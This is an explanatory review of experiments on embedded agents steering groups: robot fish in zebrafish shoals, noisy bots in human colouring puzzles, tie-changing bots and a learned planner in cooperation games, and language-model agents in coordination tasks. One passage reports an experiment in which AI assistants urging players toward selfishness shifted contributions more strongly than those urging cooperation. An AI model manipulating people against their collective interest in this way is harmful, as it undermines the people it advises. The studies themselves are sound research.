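Butail and colleagues concluded that the zebrafish did not treat the robot as another zebrafish, because they kept much closer to each other than to it. They stayed about 40 to 60 centimetres from it on average. They also did not clearly treat it as a predator, since they did not freeze more often or keep as far away as the tank allowed. The experiment shows that an artificial fish can affect the cohesion of a shoal, but not that the robot took part in a decision, because the shoal had no options to choose between.

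Papaspyros, Bonnet and colleagues (2019), in *Bidirectional interactions facilitate the integration of a robot into a shoal*, put zebrafish in a ring-shaped corridor ten centimetres wide, where they could swim only clockwise or anticlockwise. A shoal in this corridor often reverses direction, and each reversal is a small collective decision. The researchers compared shoals of six zebrafish with shoals of five zebrafish and one magnet-driven robot, which ran one of three programs. Under the first, the robot always headed for the densest part of the shoal. Under the second, it swam clockwise whatever the fish did. Under the third, it alternated between following the shoal and opposing it.

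Four times a second, the alternating robot worked out which way its neighbours were heading, giving more weight to those nearby. It then obeyed or reversed that direction. Its probability of obeying was

P(obey) = 0.95 × [1 − (n + 1)⁻⁴],

where n is the number of fish level with it or just ahead. With one such fish, the robot defied its neighbours in 11 percent of its decisions, and with five in about 5 percent, or once every five seconds on average. If its only neighbours were behind it, it always turned back.

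| Shoal | Collective reversals per minute | Average separation around the ring | Trials in which the robot was the most successful at starting reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six zebrafish | 12.4 | 35° | no robot |
| Five zebrafish and the following robot | 8.3 | 65° | 2 of 10 |
| Five zebrafish and the clockwise robot | 7.9 | 59° | never reversed |
| Five zebrafish and the alternating robot | 11.9 | 51° | 7 of 10 |

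Each condition had ten half-hour trials. Shoals with the alternating robot reversed about as often as shoals of zebrafish alone, while the other two robots made reversals much rarer. If all six members of a shoal were equally influential, each would rank as the most influential in about one trial in six. The following robot ranked first in 2 of 10 trials, close to that rate, and the alternating robot in 7 of 10. By Fisher's exact test, though, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about one time in 14.

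The results on cohesion are less clear. Papaspyros and colleagues describe shoals with the alternating robot as significantly closer together than those with the other robots, but their p-values of 0.22 and 0.53 do not support this. A third of the pairs in each mixed shoal included the robot, so a robot that lagged behind would have raised the average separation even if the fish stayed equally close to each other. The researchers filled all 210 places in their shoals from the same 60 fish, so the trials were not fully independent.

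Papaspyros and colleagues conclude that a robot must both follow and lead to belong to the shoal. However, their clockwise robot influenced the shoal's direction even though it disrupted the shoal. Shoals with this robot swam clockwise about 65 percent of the time, compared with an expected 50 percent for a shoal with no preference. The alternating robot started more reversals, but it had no preferred direction, so the experiment cannot show whether a responsive robot with a preferred direction would have done better than 65 percent.

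### Zebrafish and honeybees

Robots can also let two separate groups of animals influence each other. In *Robots mediating interactions between animals for interspecies collective behaviors*, Bonnet, Mills and colleagues (2019) linked zebrafish in Lausanne with young honeybees in Graz. A robot in each group exchanged information with the other, and the researchers report that collective decisions emerged across the two groups.

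The robots that the project built for bees do not look like bees or move around. Schmickl, Szopek and colleagues (2021), in *Social Integrating Robots Suggest Mitigation Strategies for Ecosystem Decay*, describe them as fixed posts that sense nearby bees and give off heat, vibration or a light flow of air. Very young bees wander at random and stop when they bump into another bee. In the researchers' model, they then rest for about 1 second at 28°C and 25 seconds at 36°C. Apart from random variation, the number of bees that move from the left side of an arena to the right per second is

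(α + βB_R) × B_L / τ_L,

where B_L and B_R are the numbers of bees on each side, τ_L is the resting time on the left, α is the rate at which wandering bees stop on their own, and β is the rate at which they stop because they meet others. The term βB_R creates positive feedback, since a larger cluster catches more passing bees. Warming the left side makes τ_L longer, so fewer bees leave it. A post that heats up when it senses bees therefore strengthens whichever cluster forms around it, much as company keeps a cockroach under a shelter.

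Each group also changed its usual habits. In EE World Online's *Bees and fish were able to communicate thanks to robots*, Frank Bonnet says that the bees became somewhat restless and gathered less than usual, while the fish grouped together more. Simon Garnier, a complex-systems biologist who was not involved in the study, called it "a proof of concept" in Bee Culture. EPFL, the Lausanne university where Bonnet worked, titled its account *Robots enable bees and fish to talk to each other*, which overstates the result. The bees and fish never sensed each other. Each group responded to signals from its own robots, and the robots' programs linked the two groups. The experiment does show that an embedded agent can bring in outside influence, so a group's behaviour may originate in another group that its members have never met.

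### What a tank can show about leadership

Fish following a replica in a tank may be weak evidence about leadership in the wild. The water is shallow, the trials are short, and there is usually no food to find or predator to escape. The fish may only be exploring a strange object. An open-loop replica also behaves unlike a real companion because it never reacts to the other fish.

*Using a robotic fish to investigate individual differences in social responsiveness*, the 2018 guppy study, answers part of this objection. The researchers tested 30 female guppies once with an open-loop replica and once with a live partner. The guppies kept farther from the replica than from the live fish and matched its movements less closely. However, guppies that responded strongly to the live partner also tended to respond strongly to the replica. There would be less reason to expect this if the replica had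 only aroused curiosity.

The main argument for using replicas is that they let researchers change one trait at a time. Bierbach and colleagues could not have given a live guppy a larger body without also changing how it swam. Their experiment supports the claim that size alone makes a leader somewhat easier to follow, which field observations could hardly establish.

Guppies of all sizes preferred the large replica in the tank, but size may not decide who leads in a river. Wild shoals often consist of fish of similar size. Bierbach and colleagues suggest that differences in swimming speed, or aggression from larger fish, may separate fish by size despite their preference. A tank experiment can thus correctly identify a cause and still predict the wrong pattern outdoors, where other causes also act.

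Ijspeert and colleagues propose judging a robot by whether live fish respond to it as they would to a real companion, on measures chosen in advance. The open-loop guppy replica fails that test. The alternating zebrafish robot passes on the rate of reversals, although ten trials per condition could easily be too few to detect a moderate difference. The reviewers add that even a robot that passes may change the fish's behaviour in ways the measures do not capture.

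Magnet-driven robots cannot be used in a lake because, as Schmickl and colleagues point out, they need a vehicle on the other side of the tank wall. Free-swimming robots would need better batteries and a way to navigate underwater without GPS. Ijspeert and colleagues suggest that such robots might one day guide wild fish away from oil spills or illegal fishing, but they ask researchers to first assess what harm lost robots would do.

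## Bots that helped people solve a colouring puzzle

The alternating zebrafish robot usually followed its neighbours but occasionally defied them. Two years earlier, Shirado and Christakis (2017) had tested a similar mixture on people in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*. They put three bots into groups solving a colouring puzzle, and varied the bots' positions in the network and how often they acted at random.

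### The game

Each group filled a network of 20 nodes. Every player controlled the colour of one node and could switch between green, orange and purple at any time. The group had five minutes to colour the network so that no two neighbours matched. Players saw only their own colour and those of their direct neighbours, so a player whose colour differed from all of its neighbours' could not tell whether clashes remained elsewhere. Each person earned $2 for taking part and a bonus of up to $3, which shrank as time passed and disappeared if the group failed. Nobody earned anything extra for clearing clashes around their own node.

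The researchers built a new network for each session by adding nodes one at a time and linking each to two existing nodes, favouring those that already had many links. This method, called preferential attachment, gives a few players many neighbours and most players few. Three colours were always enough, but the number of correct colourings ranged from 6 to 13,824, so some networks were much harder than others. Kearns, Suri and Montfort had already found in *An experimental study of the coloring problem on human subject networks* (2006) that people had more trouble with these kinds of networks than with networks built around cycles.

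### How a group gets stuck

Suppose four players form a line and have only two colours, A and B. Their colours are A, B, B, A, so the second and third players clash. If the second player switches to A, they stop clashing with the third but start clashing with the first. The third player has the same problem with the fourth. The first and fourth players have no clash, and switching would give them one. No single move lowers the number of clashes, even though the line has two correct colourings. Such a state is called a local minimum.

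Suppose the second player switches at random anyway. The line becomes A, A, B, A. There is still one clash, but it is now between the first two players, and the first player can remove it by switching to B.

The example assumes that players keep their colour when switching would make no difference. Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021), in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, studied simulated players who choose at random in such ties, which soon gets the line unstuck. The smallest two-colour network that can still get stuck under this rule has six nodes. Two central players are neighbours, and each also has two outer neighbours. If both central players have A and all four outer players have B, the central players clash, but if either switched, it would have two clashes instead of one.

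Someone then has to add a clash before the group can solve the puzzle. If one outer player switches to A at random, the network has two clashes, and the central player next to it has two neighbours with A and one with B. That central player switches to B, its other outer neighbour switches to A, and no clashes remain. Too much noise is also a problem, because players who keep switching at random break up correct colourings.

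### Three bots among 17 people

The bots made a decision every 1.5 seconds, about as long as people had taken to respond in a preliminary test. A bot kept its colour if that colour was already among the least common in its neighbourhood, and otherwise switched to the least common one. The researchers set the bots' behavioural noise, the share of choices made at random, at 0, 10 or 30 percent. A random choice could be the colour the bot already had, so three bots together made a random change of colour about every 7.5 seconds at 10 percent noise and about every 2.5 seconds at 30 percent.

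The bots took the three nodes with the most neighbours (central), the three with the fewest (peripheral), or three random ones. They replaced people, so the group size stayed at 20. Shirado and Christakis ran 20 sessions for each of the nine combinations of noise and location, and 30 with people only. In another 20 sessions, three central nodes kept fixed colours taken from a known solution. In all, 4,000 people each played in one of the 230 sessions. The researchers did not tell them about the bots.

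The groups without bots solved 20 of their 30 puzzles, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. The results with bots were as follows, counting an unsolved puzzle as 300 seconds:

| Location of the bots | 0% noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 12 of 20 solved, median 170.6 s | 17 of 20 solved, median 103.1 s | 10 of 20 solved, median 298.1 s |
| Peripheral | 10 of 20 solved, median 267.2 s | 13 of 20 solved, median 159.3 s | 14 of 20 solved, median 70.6 s |
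| Random | 9 of 20 solved, median 300 s | 11 of 20 solved, median 269.1 s | 10 of 20 solved, median 297.3 s |

Only the sessions with central bots and 10 percent noise differed significantly from the all-human sessions. Their median time was 56 percent shorter.

The groups with three fixed colours solved 18 of 20 puzzles, with a median time of 133.1 seconds. This was not significantly different from the result with the central 10 percent bots (P = 0.675). Shirado and Christakis conclude that bots using only local information did as well as a partial solution worked out in advance. But with 20 sessions in each condition, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference.

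### How strong the evidence is

The researchers compared each kind of bot session with the all-human sessions using a log-rank test, which compares how quickly groups finish over the whole five minutes. For centrally placed bots with 10 percent randomness, the test gave P = 0.015. However, the researchers made nine such comparisons and did not correct for the increased chance of a false positive. The simplest correction, multiplying the P value by nine, gives 0.135, which is not significant. The number of puzzles solved is weaker evidence than the speed. Groups with these bots solved the puzzle in 17 of 20 sessions, compared with 20 of 30 all-human sessions. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about one time in five if the bots made no difference.

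Other parts of the analysis are more favourable. A global test of whether all the kinds of session were equally fast gave P = 0.024, so at least two kinds probably differed, although the test does not show which. When the researchers adjusted for the number of correct colourings in each network, the comparison between central 10 percent bots and people alone gave P = 0.005, which stays just below 0.05 even when multiplied by nine.

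A regression on the 180 sessions with bots also supports the claim that the effect of noise depended on the bots' position (P = 0.02 for the interaction). The paper's text lists central placement as a significant factor by itself, but its P value in the model without interactions was 0.109.

The helpful bots made more difference on hard networks. With natural logarithms, the regression implies that on a network with 24 correct colourings, groups with central bots were about 4.7 times as likely to finish at any given moment when the bots had 10 percent noise as when they had none. On a network with 432 correct colourings, they were about two-thirds as likely. These estimates are very imprecise. The regression also left out the all-human sessions, so it compares the bots only with one another and can't show that any did better than people.

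The number of correct colourings is also an incomplete measure of difficulty. Jones and Winkeler (2026) argue in *Counting Strict Gridlock on Graphs* that it misses the difficulty that comes from seeing only part of the network. Shirado and Christakis tried a second measure, the number of steps a simple random procedure needed to find a solution, but it added little because it was so closely correlated with the first (−0.99 on logarithmic scales).

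It is harder to explain why the sessions with peripheral bots and 30 percent noise had the shortest median time, 70.6 seconds. Six of those 20 groups failed, and the difference from the all-human sessions was not significant (P = 0.285). Easier networks probably don't explain the short time, because adjusting for difficulty strengthened the result. It may have been luck, but it shows how much a median from 20 sessions can vary, and the 56 percent improvement is based on the same kind of median. The experiment gives fair evidence that slightly noisy central bots helped, but much less evidence of how much they helped or that no other combination worked.

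### What changed between the people

Shirado and Christakis found that play changed even between people who had no bot as a neighbour, so the bots did more than clear the clashes around themselves. In the all-human sessions, people made an "errant" choice, one that increased the number of clashes, at about 4 percent of their opportunities.

When the central bots had 10 percent noise, well-connected people made more errant choices than usual, and people at the edge of the network made fewer. Each additional bot of this kind among a person's neighbours raised the odds of an errant choice by about a fifth. With these bots, clashes that no single move could remove ended sooner, including those between two people who were not connected to a bot.

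A bot's random switch can spread from neighbour to neighbour in this way and loosen a deadlock several links away.

Central bots without noise reduced the number of clashes, but people also became less random, and the remaining deadlocks lasted longer. With 30 percent noise, even people at the edge became more erratic, and the number of clashes rose.

Shirado and Christakis suggest that simple bots can serve a "teaching function" by changing people's strategies. Some of the errant choices may have a simpler explanation, because a person who responds to a bot's colour just as the bot switches will sometimes create a clash by accident, without having learned anything. The researchers could have tested for learning by having the same people play again without bots, but each person took part only once.

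After each game, people rated their satisfaction with their neighbours' actions on a five-point scale. Their ratings fell as the bots' noise rose, even after the researchers allowed for whether the group solved the puzzle. People were most satisfied with the zero-noise bots, which did not reliably help. A bot that breaks a deadlock elsewhere may look to its neighbours like a player who keeps making mistakes, so groups that could choose their members might exclude the bots that help them most.

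### Telling people about the bots

In an additional experiment with 340 people, Shirado and Christakis told the players that bots were present and marked which of their neighbours were bots, but did not explain how the bots would behave. The 20 sessions used central bots with 10 percent noise and the same 20 networks as the earlier sessions with hidden bots.

Solution times did not differ significantly between disclosed and hidden bots (P = 0.435), and the bots had a similar effect on deadlocks in both cases. The researchers conclude that the bots still helped when people knew about them. But the typical time was about 50% longer with disclosed bots (153.4 seconds) than with hidden ones (103.1 seconds), so disclosure could still have made the bots substantially less helpful. The researchers also don't report a test comparing solution times for groups with disclosed bots and groups of people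 alone.

Some players changed how they played when they were told about the bots. One tried to work more with the other people, and another kept changing colour so that the bots could find a colour that suited their other neighbours. The bots had no goals that the people did not share, so the result is weak evidence about whether disclosure works as a general remedy.

### When randomness helps

In his commentary on the experiment, *Occasional errors can benefit coordination*, Gächter (2017) proposed using such bots to model human "disruptors", people who try something new without fully understanding the situation. He also pointed out that people in real organisations often have local incentives. A department that has solved its own scheduling problem may refuse to reopen it for the good of the company. Players in the colouring game lost nothing personally by accepting a temporary clash. Shirado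 and Christakis later studied a game in which private and common interests conflict, using bots that changed who was connected to whom (*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, 2020).

Simulations suggest that it matters which players act at random, and when. Jones and colleagues compared two kinds of noisy agent. One sometimes chose at random whatever its situation, as the 2017 bots did. The other did so only if it could not avoid a clash. In the six-node network described above, agents without noise got stuck with probability 29/120, or about 24 percent. If a share ρ of the agents is noisy, the probability of staying stuck is approximately

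(29/120)(1 − ρ)⁶ for agents that can choose at random at any time, and

(29/120)(1 − ρ)² for agents that do so only when they have a clash.

The exponents differ because any of the six players can free the network under the first rule, but only the two central ones can under the second. With three bots among 20 players, ρ is 0.15, which gives about 9 percent for the first rule and 17 percent for the second. A few bots therefore help more if they sometimes give up a colour that suits them.

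Random choices become harmful when almost every agent is noisy, because some agent is always disturbing a finished colouring. In that case, the most reliable rule in Jones and colleagues' simulated networks of 50 and 500 agents was to choose at random only when a clash was unavoidable and no neighbour had recently moved. The simulations used two colours and included no people. They also placed the noisy agents at random, so they do not test the advantage of central positions.

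Adding agents to a human group can also make it perform worse. In *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game*, Tuomas Takko and colleagues asked players of three colours to swap places in a network so that each colour formed a connected cluster. Thirty volunteers played four games together and reached the maximum score every time. The researchers then split them into two sets of 15 and, without telling them, filled the other 15 places in each set's games with agents. In nine games, the mixed groups never reached the maximum score within the 15 rounds allowed.

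These agents made choices using probabilities fitted to people's behaviour in an earlier version of the game, where the only goal was to complete all the clusters. They moved often and broke up clusters that were already earning points. Their unpredictability did not help because it suited a somewhat different goal from the one people now had. People also played the all-human games first in a four-hour session, so tiredness may have added to the difference.

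As of late 2026, no one appears to have repeated the colouring experiment with people. The closest later study is *Simple autonomous agents can enhance creative semantic discovery by human groups* (Ueshima, Jones and Christakis, 2024), in which 125 groups of 15 people searched for a hidden noun. Guesses closer in meaning to the noun earned more points, and players saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. In some games, two undisclosed bots took guesses from their neighbours and passed them to distant parts of the network. The bots passed on a random guess, the one most similar to the others, or the one least similar.

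None of the three bots improved the groups' results overall. The bots that passed on the most similar guess seemed to help in some of the easier versions of the search, which had no misleading clusters of high-scoring words or only narrow ones. This evidence is weak, because only two of the 12 combinations of bot and search version had effects distinguishable from zero, one of them barely. The random bots did not help at all. They do not directly test the 2017 result, because they only relayed what people had already thought of, whereas a noisy colouring bot could make a move that nobody else had made.

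*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) reports that in a related word-guessing game, groups of people and AI agents performed best while keeping their guesses varied. Groups that combined different AI systems gained some of the same benefit but did worse than the human-AI groups. Members who think differently may therefore give a group some of the variety that the colouring bots added through random choices.

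### Language models in a similar puzzle

Programmers built randomness into the 2017 bots. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, tested whether language-model agents would introduce it themselves. The study had no human players. It placed 81 agents on a grid, each with six neighbours, and gave them a colouring puzzle with three roles in place of colours, asking them to choose so that no neighbours had the same role.

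Wang offered the agents a die, a tool that picked a role at random using weights the agents set. GPT-6.2 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B rarely used it to leave a local minimum, and their grids were stuck with 17, 17 and 22 clashes after 40 rounds. But in single tests at a local minimum, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted an extra clash on a roll of the die in 21 of 96 cases, and its grid reached zero clashes in both runs, after 22 and 34 rounds. Without the die, none of the four models left the local minimum.

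Claude Opus 5.5 rolled only when it had a clash, so it stopped rolling once the grid was solved. This is close to the kind of rule that Jones and colleagues found best when nearly all agents can be noisy. By their analysis, it would be less suitable for a few bots among many people, because an agent satisfied with its own colour would never change it to free somebody else.

Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, may not be a substitute. Wang found that a higher temperature changed the wording of a model's answers but not how often it chose a costlier option. In the coordination games of *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), models made the same choice more often at the lowest temperature, which helped when they had to match and hurt when they had to differ. Even at their highest temperature, models were worse than people at choosing differently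 from each other.

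## Bots that changed who cooperates with whom

Players in the colouring game all wanted the same result, so a bot only had to help them find it. But in many groups, what is best for each member is bad for the group. In 2020, Shirado and Christakis put bots into groups with this problem and let some of the bots offer people new neighbours or the chance to cut existing ties.

### The public goods game

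Economists study this conflict with public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. Suppose four players have 100 tokens each, and the experimenter multiplies whatever they pay in by 1.5 and divides the total equally among them. If all four pay in everything, the pot grows from 400 to 600 tokens and each player ends with 150. If nobody pays in, each player keeps 100.

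Each token a player contributes returns only 1.5/4 = 0.375 tokens to that player, so contributing nothing is the most profitable choice whatever the others do. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute all 100 of their tokens, the pot grows from 300 to 450, and the free-rider ends with 212.5 tokens while the others end with 112.5 each. But if all four contribute nothing, each ends with 50 fewer tokens than if all had contributed everything.

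Shirado and Christakis used a cooperation game played on a network. In each round, a player either cooperated, which meant paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each of them 10 cents, or defected and paid nothing. The choice applied to all of the player's neighbours. Someone with five cooperating neighbours would earn 25 cents in a round by cooperating and 50 cents by defecting.

### Bots that offered to change ties

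The experiment involved 1,024 people in 64 groups of 16, with eight groups per condition. Each group started as a random network with about 30 percent of the possible ties and played 30 rounds without knowing when the game would end. After each round, the software picked 5 percent of the pairs of people at random. One person in each pair saw whether the other had just cooperated or defected and could then, without the other's consent, cut the tie between them or create one if they had none.

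In the main conditions with bots, 16 bots joined the 16 people, and each bot had a tie to one person. Together, the bots had about as many ties as three human players. In one control condition, the bots always cooperated and did nothing else. In another, they only played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying their neighbour's previous choice.

The other bots always cooperated and also gave their neighbour an extra chance to change a tie with another person. This raised the share of pairs that could change in a round from 5 to 16 percent. People could turn the offer down. The bots followed one of three rules for choosing what to offer, with these results:

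| Bots' offer | People cooperating in the first round | People cooperating in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Change a randomly chosen tie | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Form a tie to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Cut a tie to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The bots that only cooperated or played tit-for-tat did not noticeably slow the usual decline in cooperation. They put money into the group just as the other bots did, so the bots' contributions cannot explain the high final rates.

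The rise from 60.4 to 79.4 percent is statistically significant in a comparison of the eight groups' first and last rounds (P = 0.020). Part of it may reflect an unusually low start, because the first-round rate averaged 68.2 percent across the six main conditions. Groups without bots finished 43 percentage points lower, and that difference is harder to explain away.

Much of that difference appeared even when bots offered changes at random. Those groups finished almost 32 points above the groups without bots, probably because people could see how the other person had behaved and choose which changes to accept. Groups whose bots introduced people to cooperators finished close to the groups without bots, so those bots failed, but the data do not show that they did harm.

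### How cutting a tie protects a cooperator

Suppose a cooperator has five neighbours, three of whom cooperate and two of whom defect. She pays 25 cents per round and receives 30, so she gains 5 cents. A bot offers her the chance to cut her tie to one defector, and she accepts. She now pays 20 cents and still receives 30. After she cuts her tie to the other defector, she pays 15 cents and receives 30, so she gains 15.

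Suppose one of those defectors had three cooperating neighbours and was earning 30 cents per round. If two of them drop him, he earns 10 cents, less than the cooperator does. The bot has not yet changed anyone's choice to cooperate or defect. Cooperation has become more profitable only because cooperators now meet each other more often.

The cooperator would still earn more in any single round by defecting, 30 cents instead of 15, but she has a reason to cooperate because her neighbours might cut their ties to her if she defects. Cooperators gradually came to earn more than defectors in the groups with tie-cutting bots, but not in the other conditions.

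In Shirado and Christakis' regression, players were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours cooperated, and less likely when they had more neighbours overall. Cutting ties to defectors leaves a player with fewer neighbours, a larger share of whom cooperate. For the cooperator in the example, that share rises from three-fifths to all of them. The regression shows only a correlation, and cooperative people may have collected cooperative neighbours, but the pattern fits the difference between the conditions.

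It also helps explain why introductions to cooperators did not work. When a defector accepts a tie to a cooperator, the defector gains 10 cents per round. The cooperator pays 5 cents more, gets nothing back, and ends up with a less cooperative neighbourhood.

Groups lost ties from tie-cutting at first but then formed new ones, and by the last round they had about as many ties as groups without bots.

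These bots could offer players changes to their ties with third parties, which human players could not do. The bots' influence came from this ability rather than from setting an example, and the experiment does not show that an ordinary member could have had the same effect.

### A single bot, and bots that people could identify

In a second experiment, Shirado and Christakis added one bot with five ties to each of eight groups of 16 people. It was about as well connected as the average person, and it always cooperated. Its other moves depended on what its neighbours had just done:

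- If a neighbour had defected, the bot dropped that person and linked itself to a cooperator.
- If a neighbour had cooperated but was tied to a defector, it offered to cut that tie.
- If a neighbour had cooperated and was tied only to cooperators, it offered a new tie to another cooperator.

Cooperation held up significantly better than in the groups without bots (P < 0.001). The bot began by looking for cooperators to link to. Later, more than half of its interventions were offers of new ties. Such offers had failed when bots made them from the start to everyone, including defectors. The bot moved towards the edge of the network as people came to sustain cooperation without it.

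This result is probably less certain than the P value suggests. The researchers wanted to compare how cooperation changed, but their regression allowed groups to differ in their overall level of cooperation and not in how quickly it changed. They also reused the eight bot-free groups from the first experiment as the control. This bot had to know who had cooperated even among people it had no tie to, although the researchers describe the bots as using only local knowledge.

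In another eight groups, the researchers told people which neighbours were bots and which tie changes the bots had suggested. They tested disclosure only with the tie-cutting bots, and report that it did not undermine the effect. With eight groups in each condition, they could easily have missed a moderate weakening. Still, the result makes sense if people benefit because they stop paying for a defector, since they save the same amount whoever suggests cutting the tie.

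### A planner that learned which ties to recommend

Three years later, in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a program to learn its own rule. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher score. Here the score depended on how much money the group made and on the quality of the recommendations. The program trained for up to 50 million rounds on simulated players, whose behaviour the researchers had fitted to data from real groups.

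The result was a "social planner" that recommended which ties to make or break. It saw the whole network and advised the group from outside without playing, so it was not an embedded agent. People could reject its advice. The game had the same costs and benefits as in the 2020 experiment, with groups of 16 people and 15 rounds.

Across the four main conditions, 69.5 percent of people cooperated at the start. In the last round, the rate was 77.7 percent in the 13 groups with the learned planner, 61.2 percent in the 11 groups with a hand-written rule based on Shirado and Christakis' work, 57.0 percent in the 13 groups with random recommendations, and 42.8 percent in the 11 groups whose ties never changed.

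The hand-written rule separated cooperators from defectors and linked cooperators to each other, with some random recommendations added. The learned planner's recommendations were different:

| The pair's latest choices | Learned planner, if they had no tie | Learned planner, if they had a tie | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Recommended a tie 99% of the time | Recommended cutting it 3% of the time | Link them |
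| One cooperated, one defected | Recommended a tie 58% of the time | Recommended cutting it 50% of the time | Separate them |
| Both defected | Almost never recommended a tie | Almost always recommended cutting it | No specific action |

The planner was also more lenient early on, sending the average defector 1.4 recommendations per round to connect with cooperators in the first four rounds and 0.9 in the last four. Cooperators ended up in a densely connected core, while defectors tended to be at the edge with only a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators. In the 2020 regression, people were more likely to cooperate in small, cooperative neighbourhoods like these.

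A difference in method may explain why the planner succeeded when the bots that introduced people to cooperators failed. Those bots never cut a tie, whereas the planner separated defectors from each other, connected cooperators and became stricter as the game went on. The single bot of 2020 also adjusted its offers to the situation, but it cut ties with defectors instead of trying to win them over.

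McKee and colleagues tested whether the learned planner succeeded because it was lenient toward defectors. They wrote a simple "encouragement" rule that used only players' latest choices and the round number. It recommended cutting links between cooperators and defectors 4.8 percent of the time in round 1 and 72.2 percent of the time in the last round. In 14 new groups, the rule did about as well as the learned planner. Two other planners created equally dense or denser networks without the leniency, and cooperation fell under both. Reinforcement learning was therefore useful for finding the policy but not needed to carry it out.

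Under the planner, defectors on average never earned less than cooperators, so money cannot fully explain its success. McKee and colleagues suggest that a wish to be fair or to conform may have mattered. If so, changing ties can encourage cooperation in ways other than protecting cooperators' earnings.

The learned planner beat one hand-written rule, but this does not show that it would beat the simple tie-cutting bots of 2020. Those bots increased cooperation, whereas the hand-written rule only slowed its decline. The 2023 rule also mixed tie-cutting with other recommendations, and was tested over half as many rounds and without bots that always cooperated.

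### A bot that only contributed

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, gave their bot no influence over ties. The experiment put 236 participants in groups of three people and one bot. Each group played ten rounds of the four-player game described above, with 100 tokens per player per round and the same multiplier of 1.5. The bot always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI.

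Neither the strategy nor the label detectably changed contributions. In every condition, people gave about 40 to 50 tokens at first and 30 to 40 by the end. Those in AI-labelled groups gave an estimated 0.4 tokens less than those in human-labelled groups, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more. The researchers had set 5 tokens, or 5 percent of the endowment, as the smallest difference that would matter, and their test ruled out a difference that large. They call this "bounded normative equivalence", meaning that people followed the same pattern of reciprocity under both labels, not that they regarded AI as a moral equal.

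The test treats the 236 people as independent, although they played in only about 80 groups. By a rough calculation, the conclusion would hold unless the average contributions of people in the same group were correlated above about 0.4. The experiment also had no groups of four people, so it compares two labels for a bot and does not show that mixed groups behave like all-human ones.

The finding on strategy is less precise. People with a free-riding bot gave an estimated 1.1 tokens more than people whose bot gave everything, but the 95 percent interval runs from 4.5 fewer to 6.7 more. The regression also controls for the others' contributions in the previous round, which presumably include the bot's, so the estimate leaves out the most obvious way the bot could have influenced people. However, the raw averages also overlapped, which makes a large effect unlikely.

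A bot in this game had few ways to influence the other participants. They saw only the group's total, so they could not tell whether a low total came from the bot or from another person. The bot could add at most 100 tokens to a total that also depended on three people. It could not reward a contributor, avoid a free-rider or bring two contributors together. A tie-changing bot, by contrast, could alter who benefited from each person's generosity, and that change lasted into later rounds.

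Anonymity is probably not the whole explanation. In the 2020 experiment, people could see each neighbour's choice, including the bot's, and bots that only cooperated still did not prevent the decline. The successful bots cooperated in the same way and differed only in the offers they made, which is the best evidence that the tie changes mattered.

Mutzner and colleagues limit their conclusion to groups with anonymous, combined feedback, and warn that people may respond differently when they can see what the AI does. The bots followed fixed scripts, the games were short, and players could not talk to or punish each other. People formed the majority in every group, which may have weakened any reaction to the AI label.

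### When people can see and choose their partners

Later work suggests that the label does matter once people can single out the AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two players could make a deal without the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, although all of them were human. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18 percent less than those labelled as human. They were in fewer of the final agreements (83.5 percent versus 88.2 percent), but most of the earnings gap came from smaller shares when they were included.

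Experience can reverse a preference for human partners. In experiments with 975 participants, reported in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), people chose whom to trust with their money from pairs of candidates, some of them bots running the language model GPT-4o. In the first experiment, which did not identify the bots, the bots returned an average of 19.1 points out of 30, compared with 11.4 for people, yet participants chose bots no more often. When the researchers identified the bots, participants avoided them at first but came to prefer them as they learned how each type behaved. A cooperative bot may therefore need to be recognisable before its good conduct can win it partners.

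An AI can also try to change contributions by talking to people. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,283 people for *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* and gave players in groups of up to five a private AI assistant that urged them to contribute towards preventing a shared loss. These assistants raised contributions, but the effect faded after the first few of the five rounds, even though the conversations continued. Assistants that encouraged selfishness had a larger and more lasting effect. The games differ too much from those with tie-cutting bots to compare effect sizes, but the groups with tie-cutting bots were still cooperating at a high rate after 30 rounds.

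## Small fixed minorities that overturn a shared convention

In Mutzner and colleagues' public goods game, a bot that always contributed everything had no detectable effect on how much people contributed. Contributing cost people money whatever the bot did. A member who never changes their behavior may have more influence where people gain by matching each other, as they do with a convention, a shared way of acting or naming that each member follows because the others do.

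Someone who uses a different word from everyone else usually isn't understood. But several such people may form a committed minority, whose members always use the same option whatever the others do. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed members that gets the rest of the group to switch. Before 2018, estimates from mathematical models and observation ranged from 10 to 40 percent of the population.

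### Naming a face

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30 members, including confederates. Each round, the software paired members at random and showed everyone the same picture of a face, and each member typed a name for it. Both partners gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, although nobody's total could fall below zero. They then saw what their partner had typed. They did not know who the partner was or how large the group was, and they earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

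Every group soon settled on one name. The confederates then all entered a different name until the end. The researchers chose it from names, such as "Mary", that had often become conventions in earlier experiments, so that it was no worse than the group's existing one.

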